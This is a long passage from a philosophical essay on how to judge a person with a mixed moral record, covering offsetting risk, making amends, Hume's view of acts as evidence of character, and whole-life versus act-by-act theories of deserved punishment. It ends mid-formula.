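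Barry and Cullity also describe people who go boating above a town that gets its water from the river. Meg's motorboat releases a toxin, and she runs an extractor that removes as much as she adds. Greg's boat releases the same amount, but he runs his extractor in a different river. Barry and Cullity don't see how he can justify endangering one town by making another safer. So although they defend carbon offsets, they agree that helping one group doesn't make up for endangering another. They disagree with Stefánsson about whether Nikita is more like Meg or Greg. Mara is like Greg, because her rescues did nothing to protect the man she killed.

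Even on their account, a reduction in risk doesn't always count in a person's favour. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, describes a man paid by his town to remove 100 units of toxin. He removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 back. He can't use the removal to justify his trip, because he already owed it to the town. In another case, he pays his neighbour Ned to cancel an equally dirty trip, then goes boating himself. Barry and Cullity hold that this doesn't make his trip permissible, a view that also counts against the many carbon offsets that pay for other people's cleaner cooking stoves. Berkey agrees about Ned if there is no way to remove the toxin, because then nobody may go boating, and the man has taken Ned's place in doing wrong. But if the man could have removed the toxin for $100 and chose to pay Ned $100 instead, Berkey thinks the people downstream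 have much less to object to.

Offsetting also has a timing problem, because people usually emit before they offset, and the danger is higher in between. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) makes this point against Elson, who also defends offsets on the grounds that they leave everyone's overall risk unchanged. Barry and Cullity calculate in reply that if a lifetime's emissions would shorten other people's lives by about six months in total, offsetting them with an average delay of a year reduces the loss to about four hours. They think convenience or enjoyment might justify a loss of that size, as it does when people drive.

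John and colleagues object to the whole risk-based approach. In their example, a mercenary named Carolina fires almost straight up so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians about thirty seconds later. She then has a change of heart and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Somebody will put it on, but she can't tell who. If the vest lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, nobody is in greater danger than before she fired, but Carolina has still acted wrongly.

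This example is weaker than it looks because Carolina was trying to kill people and Nikita isn't. Barry and Cullity claim only that enough offsetting removes the complaint about undue risk. They allow that other complaints may remain, so they can still condemn Carolina for her intention. A fairer test would be a wedding guest who fires into the air for fun, hoping to hit nobody, and then throws a vest into the crowd. Most people would probably condemn him too, although the case is less clear than Carolina's. John and colleagues also have another argument against accepting offsets like Nikita's, but it concerns how to limit offsetting to small harms, which is part of the licence problem.

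### What a wrongdoer owes the victim

Defenders of this view hold that a wrongdoer owes something to the person he wronged, which he can't provide by helping strangers. John and colleagues cite the legal philosophers John Gardner and Joseph Raz for the idea that repair is a conditional duty, one that applies if you have already done wrong. For example, if Hiroki has broken a bone in Gemma's foot, he ought to make up for her loss. This wouldn't erase the wrong, but he might commit a second wrong by failing to do it.

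This makes compensation difficult to score. Someone using the additive rule might give Hiroki points for paying Gemma's bills, perhaps enough to bring him back to zero. But if he owed her the money, he was only doing his duty, as Mara was in the years she paid her taxes, and she got no points for that. Scored that way, Hiroki avoids losing more points by paying but doesn't regain those he lost by dropping the brick.

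Money may not be enough in any case. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that reparation deals with the harm a wrongdoer caused, while repentance, apology and penance deal with the attitude he showed towards the victim in causing it. If Hiroki dropped the brick out of spite and then sends Gemma a cheque without a note, the cheque may cover her bills, but for all she knows he would happily do it again. Swinburne doesn't think every wrong calls for all four responses. He holds that a sincere apology is always necessary, and that after a serious injury the wrongdoer must also try to repair the harm as far as he can, though the victim may excuse him from the rest.

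An article in Public Seminar gives four conditions for a sincere apology: the wrongdoer confesses to the act, admits that it was unjust, repents, and asks for forgiveness. "I'm sorry you were upset" meets none of them. The article also distinguishes acknowledging guilt from being punished for it. A man who serves ten years in prison while insisting that his victim deserved the harm has made no amends. If he accepts the sentence as just, serving it can be a kind of penance, because he willingly endures hardship to show that he means his apology.

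The fullest philosophical treatment of the subject is probably Linda Radzik's book *Making Amends* (2009). Radzik starts from the idea that wrongs damage relationships, according to Calhoun's review of the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on atonement (2023) explains that she defines making amends as doing whatever morality requires in response to having done wrong, and argues that it should aim at a certain kind of reconciliation. If that is right, the ten people Mara rescued can't receive amends for the killing, because she had done nothing to damage her relationship with them.

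Other people can sometimes help make amends, however. The definitions of atonement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allow for a third party to atone on the wrongdoer's behalf, and for atonement that only partly repairs a relationship. The philosopher Victor Tadros goes further, in an argument that John and colleagues describe. If two wrongdoers have each harmed someone, and each could compensate the other's victim more efficiently than his own, they may have a duty to swap. Each then helps a person he never harmed, but this makes amends only because both victims receive compensation, and Mara has made no such arrangement.

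### Forgiveness, and victims who have died

When Gemma forgives Hiroki, she gives up her resentment and may release him from whatever he still owes her. Her forgiveness doesn't make dropping the brick permissible, because if it had been permissible, she would have had nothing to forgive.

Gemma doesn't have to become Hiroki's friend, either. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Atonement*, forgiving someone means being open to reconciliation. The two are reconciled only if the wrongdoer becomes open to it too, which takes at least remorse and repentance. Another philosopher mentioned there argues that a victim can have reasons not to forgive someone who has partly atoned, if forgiving would be bad for either of them. On Swinburne's view, Gemma has no duty to forgive Hiroki even if he atones fully, but his guilt would then eventually disappear without her forgiveness.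 Swinburne also warns against treating a serious wrong as if it had never happened when the wrongdoer hasn't apologised, because this fails to take seriously the attitude the wrongdoer showed.

Someone judging Hiroki from outside should be careful about giving him credit for being forgiven. Suppose two drunk drivers each break a cyclist's leg, then make the same apology and payment. One cyclist forgives and the other doesn't. The first driver is luckier, but he is no less to blame for driving drunk. It makes more sense to give both drivers credit for the apology and the payment, because those are things they did.

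The dead can't forgive anyone or accept an apology. If the man Mara killed had children, they would have their own claim for the loss of their father, and compensating them wouldn't meet his. She could still confess, repent and accept her sentence. She could also take up something he cared about, as John did in Silverstein's example. This could do the victim good only if something can be good for a person who has died, and philosophers disagree about that.

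Even if it can, the victim will never be reconciled with the killer, so a murderer can make only partial amends if full amends require reconciliation. This may sound harsh to someone who has sincerely repented, but the alternative is worse, because if the debt disappeared with the victim, a robber would owe less if he killed his victim than if he left him alive.

### Forty years of helping strangers

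The hardest case for this view is a murderer whose victim left no family to help and no known cause to support. He confesses, serves his sentence, and spends forty years nursing dying people in a hospice. Another man commits the same crime, serves the same sentence and repents just as sincerely, but spends his forty years fishing. If good done elsewhere can't cancel a wrong, it seems we have to judge the two men alike and give the nursing no weight.

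The best reply is that the nurse deserves praise for his work but no less blame for the murder. Both men are equally to blame for what they did, but only the nurse has spent forty years caring for the dying. Silverstein judges John in roughly this way. This approach will seem natural to anyone with a local theory of desert, on which people deserve particular responses for particular acts.

The same reply weakens the argument that used the foster parent who cheats a customer to support adding acts up. We can blame her and the other shopkeeper equally for cheating and still admire her for fostering. We don't need to subtract one act from the other to see that only she has done something admirable.

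The nurse's work can also express repentance, which Mara's earlier rescues couldn't. But he would be wrong to think that enough hours at the hospice would settle his debt, because his patients cannot release him from it, however grateful they are.

Keeping praise and blame separate becomes awkward when someone has to make a single decision. Suppose a hospice wants to name a ward after a nurse who also committed a murder. If the name is meant to thank him for his work, the murder may not be a good reason against it. But if the name is meant to hold him up as a good man, the hospice has to decide what kind of person he is now, and it can't do that by praising the nursing and condemning the murder separately.

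## The view that acts count as evidence of character

On the third main view of mixed records, acts are signs of lasting traits, and to judge a person is to judge those traits. Judging a nurse who committed a murder and then spent forty years caring for the dying therefore means working out what such a person is probably like. A hospice that has to decide what kind of man he is now can treat his record as evidence.

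The classic version of this view comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. He wrote that acts are "temporary and perishing". Even if an act breaks every moral rule, he argued, we can hold it against the person only if it came from something durable in their character. Otherwise, the person would be as untainted after a terrible crime as at birth.

Hume found support for this view in the excuses people accept. We don't blame people for what they do by accident or in ignorance. We also blame hasty acts less than planned ones, which he explained by saying that a hasty temper operates only now and then and doesn't infect the whole character. His account also fits the case of a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial. Even the most careful nurse would have done the same, so we can't infer anything about her character from the injection.

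Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, said that an act is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of a quality or character. His reason was partly psychological. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* explains, he thought that holding someone responsible consists in feeling approval or disapproval, which are calm forms of love and hatred. We love and hate people, not events, so we can't have these feelings about an act until we infer something about the person from it. Kauppinen (2015), in *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, points out that Hume seems to slide from describing how we blame people to saying when blame is justified.

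Virtue ethicists, who make good character the central idea in ethics, traditionally hold that properly assessing an act requires a view of the agent's virtues or vices, according to Luvisotto and Roessler in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*. Critics reply that we ordinarily judge acts without such a view, and that there is nothing wrong with doing so. Rosalind Hursthouse defines a right act as what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. Under this definition the standard is an ideal person, so a good person can still act wrongly, and Mara's rescues can't make the killing right.

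Psychologists have proposed a similar theory of how people actually judge each other. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people often care more about whether a person is good or bad than whether an act was right or wrong, and that they weigh each act by how much it reveals about character. Good acts tend to reveal less than bad ones because people often have ulterior motives for them. Rare and extreme acts reveal more, as do acts that require personal sacrifice. A less harmful act can therefore reflect worse on a person's character than a more harmful one. In one experiment, participants thought it was worse to beat a girlfriend than her cat, but judged the man who beat the cat more coldhearted.

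### Ten wallets and a tortured animal

Probability theory can make this view precise. Suppose everyone is either decent or callous, and we know how often each kind of person does certain things when they have the chance. The figures here are invented.

| Act | Decent people | Callous people | Effect on the odds of decency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 90% | 60% | Multiplied by 1.5 |
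| Torturing an animal | 0.1% | 5% | Divided by 50 |

The last column comes from dividing the rate for decent people by the rate for callous people, which gives the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If 80% of people are decent, the odds that a stranger is decent are 4 to 1. Suppose we learn that he once tortured an animal, and that this divides the odds by 50. They fall to 0.08 to 1, which is about a 7% chance that he is decent. Then we learn that he has also returned some wallets, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Nine wallets multiply them by about 38, which isn't quite enough to cancel the torture, and ten multiply them by about 58. With ten wallets and one tortured animal, his odds are about 4.6 to 1, so he is slightly more likely to be decent than a stranger we know nothing about.

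This calculation is like the additive rule in one respect, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each wallet adds 0.41 and the torture subtracts 3.91. But these numbers measure how well an act distinguishes decent people from callous ones, not how much good or harm it does. Pressing a button that saved a thousand lives would score zero if decent and callous people were equally likely to press it.

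The calculation is wrong to multiply by 1.5 ten times. Doing so assumes that a callous person who has returned one wallet is no more likely than other callous people to return the next, and likewise for decent people. That is rarely true. Suppose 60% of callous people want a good reputation and return every wallet they find, while the other 40% return none. Among decent people, 90% return every wallet and 10% return none. Returning the first wallet still multiplies the odds that someone is decent by 1.5, but returning the next nine doesn't change them, because anyone who returned the first was certain to return the rest. The chance that the torturer is decent is then about 11%, however many wallets he returns.

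Easy circumstances can weaken the evidence from a whole series of good acts in the same way. If he found all ten wallets at work, where a colleague collects lost property every evening, perhaps 99% of decent people and 98% of callous ones would have handed them in. He would then have to return nearly four hundred wallets to cancel the evidence from the torture. An evaluator who hears only that he "returned ten wallets" can't tell which of these calculations to use.

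Even when the acts are independent, the calculation supports conclusions only about his character. It doesn't make torturing the animal permissible, because it doesn't measure whether the act was wrong. He also couldn't return wallets in advance so that he could torture an animal later with a clear conscience. Hardly any decent person would make such a plan, so the plan would be strong evidence that he was callous.

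### Time, reform and motive

The order of a person's acts matters because people change. If they didn't, it wouldn't matter whether the torture came before or after the wallets, since multiplication gives the same result in any order. Suppose that over twenty years half of all callous people become decent, and no decent people become callous. If a man tortured an animal last week, the chance that he is decent is still 7%. If he did it twenty years ago and we know nothing about him since, it is 54%. Wallets he has returned since the torture count for more than wallets he returned before it, because they are evidence of what he is like now. Unlike the additive rule, this gives us a reason to think better of Silverstein's John than of a man who did the same good work first and killed at the end.

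Reform can change the verdict completely. Hume held that repentance "wipes off every crime" if the person's life and manners reform as well. He argued that acts make someone a criminal only by proving that he has criminal principles, and that they stop proving this once the principles change. If the murderer who went fishing for forty years reformed as thoroughly as the one who nursed the dying, their characters are now equally good. We have better evidence of the nurse's reform, because nursing the dying tests kindness more than fishing does.

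But Hume's explanation excuses too many people. Suppose a stroke leaves a murderer gentle without making him regret anything. His crime no longer shows what he is like, so by Hume's reasoning he is no longer a criminal. Most people would think he was still to blame for the murder.

Motive matters on this view because it affects what an act reveals. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, asks why we praise or blame some people much less than others for the same acts. One of her examples is Flaubert's Madame Bovary, whose piety seems suspicious because she dwells so much on the trains of ladies' gowns. If vain people would behave just as she does, her behaviour is poor evidence of devotion. An evaluator who adds up acts needs a separate discount for bad motives, whereas one who treats acts as evidence doesn't, because the motive already affects how much an act shows about character. Some apparently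 good acts even count against a person. If a man starts bringing expensive presents to a lonely widow the week she decides to rewrite her will, we may reasonably think less of him.

### A good person who kills once

If we may blame people only for acts that come from their character, a good person who commits one murder out of character seems to escape blame. *The Out of Character Objection to the Character Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Hartman and Matheson, 2022) quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher David Brink. Brink argues that tying blame to character would excuse Richard Herrin for deliberately murdering Bonnie Garland because the murder was out of character, even though there was no evidence that his thinking or self-control was seriously impaired.

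Hartman and Matheson reply that people usually mean something weaker by "out of character". They define a character trait as a stable disposition to notice, think, feel and act in certain ways across a broad enough range of situations, and the disposition must help make someone a good or bad person. A person may have such a trait but seldom act on it. Someone who grew up among thieves may be disposed to steal before stealing anything. Sally, who is generally tight-fisted, may have a weak generous streak that leads her to pay for everyone's dinner. The first theft and Sally's generosity surprise us, but both still come from the person's character.

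Hartman and Matheson consider seven meanings of "out of character" and think only one could refute the link between blame and character. In that sense, the person acts for a reason unconnected to any of their traits, however weak or hidden. In one of their cases, a normally mild professor learns that his paper has been rejected and harshly reproaches a teaching assistant. We could stipulate that none of his traits contributed to the outburst, but in real life he would probably have had a slight tendency to anger that the bad news set off. They doubt that anyone can point to a real case where no such explanation is available.

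This defence makes it very easy for an act to be in character. According to Kauppinen, the philosopher George Sher suspects that almost anyone would do almost any kind of bad thing in some conceivable circumstances. If a disposition that appears once in a lifetime is enough for blame, it seems we are all to blame for things we have never done. Kauppinen answers that we are to blame for bad character only when it shows itself in what we think, say or do. That protects people who have done nothing, but it means that if two men have the same murderous disposition and only one acts on it, only he is to blame for a murder, and their characters can't explain the difference.

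According to a review of his book *In Praise of Blame* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Sher also objects that blame can't always depend on a general vice, because people with no general vices sometimes do bad things.

Hume may not have tied blame to lasting traits. Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”*, argues that Hume called the mental causes of an act "durable" only because they outlast the act, perhaps by a few minutes. On this reading, a single strong desire to murder can be a vice even in someone who never felt such a desire before and never will again. Hume could then blame Herrin without difficulty. But if a vice can last only a few minutes, we learn much less about the rest of a person's life from finding one.

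Kauppinen's own solution is to distinguish two kinds of blame. *Reactive blame* is a feeling such as resentment or indignation at the attitude someone showed in what they did, and it calls for an apology. *Relational blame* means withdrawing trust, affection or goodwill. If a kind friend makes one cutting remark under stress, you may resent it without trusting or liking them less, because it doesn't reflect what they are generally like. Kauppinen thinks that Hume's theory works for relational blame, but that reactive blame doesn't require a bad character behind the act.

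This is convincing for a cutting remark, but less so for a murder. Suppose a gentle friend deliberately killed someone, and we could be certain that he would never hurt anyone again. Few of us could carry on the friendship as before. Even if a murder always reveals a terrible trait, our certainty about the future ought to make that trait matter less, yet it doesn't seem to restore the friendship. Some acts apparently damage relationships whatever they reveal about character. The evidence view is therefore a better guide to Mara's character than to how much we should blame her for the killing.

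### Whether people have stable traits

The evidence view assumes that people have fairly stable characters for their acts to reveal. Research in social psychology suggests that mundane features of a situation greatly affect how well people behave. Some philosophers, known as situationists, conclude that few people, if any, have broad traits such as honesty or generosity. Someone with the broad trait of temperance, for example, would drink the right amount at home, at parties, on dates and when tired, whereas some people do so only in certain situations.

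According to Hartman and Matheson's summary, the philosopher John Doris proposes that people have many *local traits*, each tied to a narrow set of circumstances, so someone might be temperate in public but not alone. If that is right, the wallet calculation fails for a deeper reason than the lack of independence, because returning wallets and torturing an animal are evidence about different traits. Even if a man returned ten thousand wallets, we might learn nothing about whether our dog would be safe with him. Similarly, we may learn from Mara's rescues that she is brave when a stranger is in danger, but very little about how she behaves towards someone she hates.

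Christian Miller agrees that few people have the traditional virtues and vices, but he thinks people do have broad, mixed traits. Someone with a mixed trait of helpfulness helps in some situations and not in others, and the same trait explains both. This fits ordinary experience well, but almost anything a person does can then count as showing another side of the trait, and Miller admits that it is unclear what behaviour would be inconsistent with it. If a trait would lead someone to help and to refuse equally often in the same circumstances, neither act is evidence of the trait.

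Miller's view can still support judgments of character if people's mixed traits differ in detail. One person may help unless she is in a hurry, and another only when somebody is watching. To discover such differences, an evaluator would need to know the circumstances of each act. The evaluator could then describe when someone can be trusted, but "decent" and "callous" would be poor labels for most people. Such a description might be the best available answer to whether Mara is a good person.

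### People who never face the test

A person's record covers only the situations they happened to face. Hume thought this limit shouldn't affect our esteem for them. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", he wrote, and we go on admiring a benevolent man in a dungeon where he can't help anybody. The same should be true of vice. A cruel man who has never had anyone in his power may have a spotless record, but it is weak evidence of his character.

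Mara could rescue people from a river only because she was nearby when they fell in. A neighbour who lives inland might be just as brave and have rescued no one. The additive rule puts Mara 100 points ahead. An evaluator who treats acts as evidence can accept that the neighbour may be equally brave, but has no way of finding out.

Luck also affects how acts turn out. Kauppinen discusses an example from Adam Smith in which two men recklessly throw stones over a wall. One stone lands harmlessly and the other kills somebody. Both throws are equally good evidence of recklessness, so on Hume's view the men should be equally to blame, yet in practice we blame and punish the killer more. Kauppinen leaves this problem unsolved, but notes that it is puzzling on most other theories of blame too.

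Character is partly a matter of luck. Hume thought that we mostly don't choose our characters and can hardly change them in any important respect, which suggests that the reform he said would wipe off a crime is very rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that luck affects morality. That may seem unfair to a man whose violent childhood made him violent. Kauppinen thinks fairness may require us to resent such a man less, although it can still be reasonable to withdraw our affection and keep our distance.

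## Whether desert depends on a whole life or on each act

Suppose two men commit equally serious assaults. One had a happy childhood, and the other had a violent childhood that made him violent. The two seem to deserve the same punishment if we look only at the assaults, but if we look at their whole lives, we may think the second man deserves less, because he had already suffered more than his share before he hurt anyone.

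People who compare whole lives in this way are relying on the *whole-life theory of desert*. On this theory, people deserve a lifetime level of well-being that matches their lifetime virtue. To apply it to Mara, we would estimate how virtuous she has been and how well her life has gone so far, then check whether the two match. Strictly speaking, only the totals at the end of her life count. But nobody knows how the rest of her life will go, so it is reasonable to try to keep the two matched throughout.

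In symbols, let V be a person's lifetime virtue, D(V) the well-being that someone with that much virtue deserves, and W the well-being they have actually had. Then

gap = W − D(V)

If the gap is positive, the person has had a better life than they deserve, and from the standpoint of desert it would be good for them to lose something. If it is negative, it would be good for them to gain something. The formula doesn't specify how to measure V. One evaluator might add up a person's acts, and another might treat the acts as evidence of character.

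Leibniz, Kant, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross held some version of the theory. Shelly Kagan's book *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) is probably the most thorough modern work on desert. Kagan treats well-being as the main thing people deserve and virtue as the main basis for deserving it. He prefers to assess desert over whole lives, though not all his arguments depend on this.

### The case for looking at a whole life

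Much of the theory's appeal comes from a picture of divine justice, in which an all-knowing god deciding who enters heaven would consider everything a person had ever done. The legal scholar Adam Kolber compares judging people only by their current crime to admitting them to heaven based only on what they did on weekends.

Basing desert on a whole life is attractive partly for the same reason as adding up acts, since one crime is not all there is to a person. It seems harsh to judge an extraordinarily selfless parent who robbed a bank by the robbery alone. The theory also seems to explain why a habitual thief deserves more punishment than a decent person who steals once.

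Kolber doesn't accept the whole-life theory himself. He is a consequentialist who thinks we should punish people only when it does enough good (Ryu and Sewell, 2025, *Punishing to Send a Message*). He uses the theory to challenge retributivists. He thinks it captures what people find attractive about desert better than its rivals do, yet doesn't support the punishments retributivists want.

### A robber who deserves no punishment

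Retributivists usually want punishment to be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, which depends on how much harm the offender caused or risked and how culpable he was. Being kind to old people doesn't make a bank robbery less serious, so a punishment can be proportionate without matching what someone deserves over a whole life.

| Person | Well-being deserved | Well-being so far | Gap |
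|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron, poor through injustice and decent until he robs a bank | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Felix, rich, who robs a bank in the same way | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Hugo, an idle heir who has committed no crime | 50 | 70 | +20 |

Because he robbed the bank, Aaron deserves a lower level of well-being, say 50 instead of 60, but his life has gone even worse than that. Prison would widen the gap, so the whole-life theory implies that he deserves no punishment. It also implies that Felix deserves to lose 20 units for an identical robbery, and that Hugo deserves to lose 20 although he has robbed nobody. Ross recognized the difficulty about people like Aaron in 1930, when he wrote that criminals may be "more sinned against than sinning".

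A defender of the theory can add a moral constraint against punishing the innocent. This would rule out imprisoning Hugo, but it wouldn't give the state a desert-based reason to imprison Aaron.

Illness and accidents raise a similar problem. If the aim is for offenders to suffer a certain amount, it shouldn't matter where the suffering comes from. Tomlin points out in *Time and Retribution* (2013) that we would then have to tell the victim of an attempted murder that his attacker, Bob, deserves no punishment because Bob has cancer and will die young. Many people would be willing to show Bob mercy, but that is different from thinking he doesn't deserve prison.

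The idea of a deserved level of well-being also has an odd consequence for people who are doing very well. *Against Desert Part 3*, a post on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, argues that if finite virtue deserves only finite well-being, making people unimaginably well off would be bad in one respect, even if nobody lost anything by it. A reader replied that there may be no such level, and that desert may only discount the value of a person's well-being. A cruel man's happiness would then be worth less than a kind man's but still worth something, except in extreme cases. This is more plausible, but it gives a judge no level to aim at when deciding how much to punish someone.

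Retributivists could also try to remove the conflict by defining a proportionate punishment as any punishment the offender deserves. The political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström objects that a slap on the wrist might then be the proportionate punishment for a murder. He can imagine a murderer deserving so little, but he can't imagine anyone calling that punishment proportionate. He thinks retributivists should give up the whole-life theory instead.

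### How much of a record to count

Duus-Otterström sorts theories of desert by breadth (whether they count a single act or everything a person has done) and by time (whether they count only the present or the past as well). Either breadth can be combined with either time, so there are four kinds of theory, and Mara's judge would consider different things under each.

| | Present only | Past as well |
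|---|---|---|
| **One kind of act** | The killing | The killing and any earlier crimes |
| **All acts** | Everything she has done recently | Everything she has ever done |

The whole-life theory counts all of a person's acts, past and present. Duus-Otterström thinks most people who want to count all of someone's present acts will end up accepting it, because wanting a complete picture is also a reason to count past acts.

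Duus-Otterström defends the local theory of desert, which treats each act separately. The philosopher Joel Feinberg earlier divided deserved treatment into five kinds: prizes, grades, rewards and punishments, praise and blame, and compensation. What makes someone deserve a good grade is different from what makes them deserve a punishment. Duus-Otterström adds that these kinds are independent, so getting too little of one doesn't justify getting more or less of another.

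Kolber objects that the local theory ignores most of what people deserve. Duus-Otterström answers that the selfless parent still deserves credit for her parenting, but not a lighter punishment for breaking the law. Kolber also says that proportionate punishments would nearly always be too harsh for people with good records. This is true only if "too harsh" means harsher than they deserve for their whole lives, whereas a local theorist uses it to mean harsher than they deserve for the crime.

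### Bert, Betty, two thieves and Carl

In a case Duus-Otterström calls *Helpful Scoundrel*, Bert has lied and cheated his way to a successful corporate career and a comfortable life. One day, out of character, he runs into traffic to save a stranger's dog, wanting nothing in return. It seems obvious that the owner should thank him. But Bert is much happier than his record merits, even with the rescue included, and thanks would probably make him happier. The whole-life theory therefore implies that, as far as desert goes, it would be better if the owner insulted him.

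People generally enjoy being thanked, so a defender of the theory can't easily reply that it concerns well-being and that gratitude is a separate matter. Duus-Otterström can find only a few ways for Bert to deserve thanks without a conflict. The thanks might make him miserable or have no effect on him, or the owner might thank him and then kick him in the leg to cancel out the pleasure. The natural thought that he deserves thanks from the owner and scorn from the people he cheated doesn't help either, because it gives up the idea of one overall level of desert.

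The whole-life theory does better if Bert's life has gone exactly as well as he deserves up to the moment he sees the dog. Saving the dog makes him a little more virtuous, so he deserves to be a little happier. The trouble arises because he was already better off than he deserved, as many people like him presumably are.

Duus-Otterström accepts that a much nicer person who saved the dog would deserve no more thanks than Bert. He also admits that it would be fanatical to insist on praising Bert for saving the dog if Bert were a mass murderer. He explains this by saying that Bert would still deserve the praise, but would deserve so much blame that the praise would hardly matter. That seems right, but anyone deciding how to treat Bert would then have to compare the praise with the blame, even though the local theory keeps them separate when judging what he deserves.

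Betty once escaped punishment for a crime, and now she does someone a favour. On the whole-life theory, it might be good if that person didn't thank her, since this would make up for some of the punishment she missed. On the local theory, two things would have gone wrong, because Betty would have received too little punishment for the crime and too little gratitude for the favour. The local theory is more convincing here, because if the person had never heard of the crime and simply forgot to thank her, hardly anyone would say that justice had been partly done.

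The case of the two thieves is more favourable to the whole-life theory. They have just committed similar thefts, but one has stolen many times before and the other never has. Most people think the repeat offender deserves more punishment. Duus-Otterström replies that we should first ask whether the repeat offender has already been punished for the earlier thefts. If he has, he no longer deserves punishment for them, and it is less strange to say that both men now deserve the same. If he has not, he still deserves punishment for each one. A longer sentence for the latest theft might then give him what he deserves overall, although there are good legal reasons not to punish people for crimes they haven't been charged with.

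This reply explains the case of the thief who was never caught, but it explains less well the common belief that someone who steals again after prison is worse because he had been warned. Duus-Otterström tends to think that past offences don't make a new one more serious, though he sees arguments on both sides. A local theorist who disagrees with him can count earlier thefts without also counting the thief's kindness to his mother.

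Carl's case, *Robberies*, is the hardest for the local theory. A court convicts Carl of a bank robbery he didn't commit, and he serves five years. Nobody discovers the mistake. After his release, he robs a bank in exactly the way the court thought he had robbed the first one, a crime that deserves five years. If we look only at the real robbery, he should serve five more years, making ten years for one crime. Kolber thinks this is more than Carl deserves, and that retributivists need a broader account of desert to explain why.

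Duus-Otterström answers that we can count the first five years without counting everything else about Carl, such as whether he is nice to pets. Duus-Otterström also suggests that perhaps we shouldn't count those years, because the state owes Carl a public apology and a large cheque for its mistake. Kolber thinks that credit against the second sentence would compensate Carl more accurately, but the local theory doesn't aim to leave him as well off as if the mistake had never happened. Credit would also have a strange effect if Carl knew about it, since he would leave prison able to rob one bank without serving more time, which is a small instance of the licence problem.

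The puzzle also arises in ordinary sentencing. American courts usually subtract the time a defendant spent in jail before trial from the sentence. Kolber (2013) observes in *Against Proportional Punishment* that this is hard to reconcile with proportionate punishment. The state presumes that people awaiting trial are innocent and doesn't detain them as punishment. So if an offender deserves two years of punishment and the judge subtracts a year for detention, he gets only one. Kolber suggests that people really want all harsh treatment to be proportionate, not just punishment. But then retributivists also have to consider that prisons differ, that some prisoners suffer more than others in the same conditions, and that a conviction can make life harder for decades.

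That would take them much of the way to the whole-life theory. But a local theorist need not go that far, because the detention and the sentence are both responses to the same accusation, whereas Carl's first five years had nothing to do with the second robbery.

### When the vicious are happier

Duus-Otterström admits that one objection to the local theory has some force. If people get what they deserve for one thing at a time, nothing ensures that the virtuous will end up happier than the vicious. He doesn't think a local theorist can fix this by making lifetime well-being one more area of desert. Nearly everything affects well-being, so the new area would include the others.

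He expects the problem to be smaller in practice than in theory. Good people do more good things and so deserve more thanks and rewards, and bad people deserve more blame and punishment. If everyone got exactly what they deserved on each occasion, good people would probably tend to be better off, and he isn't sure what else desert could require.

Suppose a cheerful bully doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, and a kind woman has suffered from depression all her life. Everyone has blamed him and thanked her when they should, but he is still far happier. Many people will feel that something is wrong. Their concern for the woman may be compassion, since they would want her to recover even if she had never done anyone a favour. But someone who also wishes the bully were less happy, even if that would help nobody, has a reason to prefer the whole-life theory.

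### Whether desert changes during a life

According to *Against Desert Part 3*, Kagan briefly proposes that what a person deserves stays the same throughout their life. The post calls this view crazy. It would mean that the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer deserved to suffer as a baby, and that a reformed killer deserves no better than an active one. It would also mean that what you deserve today might depend on whether lead gets into your water next year and makes you violent.

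The post finds a problem with each of the obvious alternatives. If desert depends on your character at the moment, then someone who takes a pill that makes them evil for an afternoon deserves to suffer then as much as a lifelong villain. If it depends on your average conduct so far, then someone who was evil for a hundred million years and good for the last thousand still deserves to suffer. If it depends on the recent past, then a perfectly moral person who takes a version of the pill that lasts fifty years will deserve to suffer. Giving the recent past much more weight than the distant past still produces a strange result in either the fifty-year case or the hundred-million-year case. The post concludes that desert is a relic of vengeful emotions.

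These arguments work best against theories that give each person a single level of desert at each moment. On a local theory, people deserve punishment for things they did, and a pill can affect how culpable they were. Someone who swallowed it unknowingly may not be culpable at all. The long-reformed villain is still a problem. If nobody ever punished him, the local theory seems to imply that he deserves punishment as much now as he did a hundred million years ago.

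One solution is to let desert fade as a person changes psychologically. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a convict deserves less punishment if his psychological connections to the person he was at the time of the crime have weakened, and may deserve none if they are very weak. A reader of the post suggested something similar, giving special weight to whether the person still has the same values. This works well for the ancient villain, but it has the same drawback as Hume's account of reform, because a stroke that changed a murderer's values would reduce the punishment he deserved.

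The post also asks readers to imagine having a virus that will slowly turn them into sociopaths. It argues that if desert exists, they ought to hope their lives go badly afterwards, but that nobody should ever hope for that for its own sake. Someone who believes in desert can deny the second claim, since people who have done terrible things sometimes think they ought to suffer for them. It is also doubtful that anyone would be culpable for what a virus made them do.

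### Punishment before the crime

If only lifetime totals count, it shouldn't matter whether a punishment comes before or after the crime. Carl's judges might know that he is innocent of the first robbery, be certain that he will commit the second when they release him, and imprison him for five years in advance. On the view that desert never changes, he already deserves this, just as Dahmer deserved punishment as an infant.

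A whole-life theorist can avoid recommending early punishment by counting only what people have done so far. Carl then deserves no punishment for the second robbery until he commits it. But once he does, the suffering of his five bad years still counts, so he may deserve little or no further punishment.

Local theorists can rule out early punishment more firmly, because on their view a person deserves punishment for something he has already done. People who think the purpose of punishment is to express condemnation have a further objection. Ryu and Sewell argue that punishing an innocent person is never fitting, however much good it does, because it falsely represents him as guilty. Punishing Carl before he has robbed anyone seems unfitting for the same reason.

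### Short and harsh, or long and light

Even when punishment comes after the crime, retributivists have to decide how much delay matters. Tomlin starts from the plausible idea that the quantity of a punishment is

P = S × t

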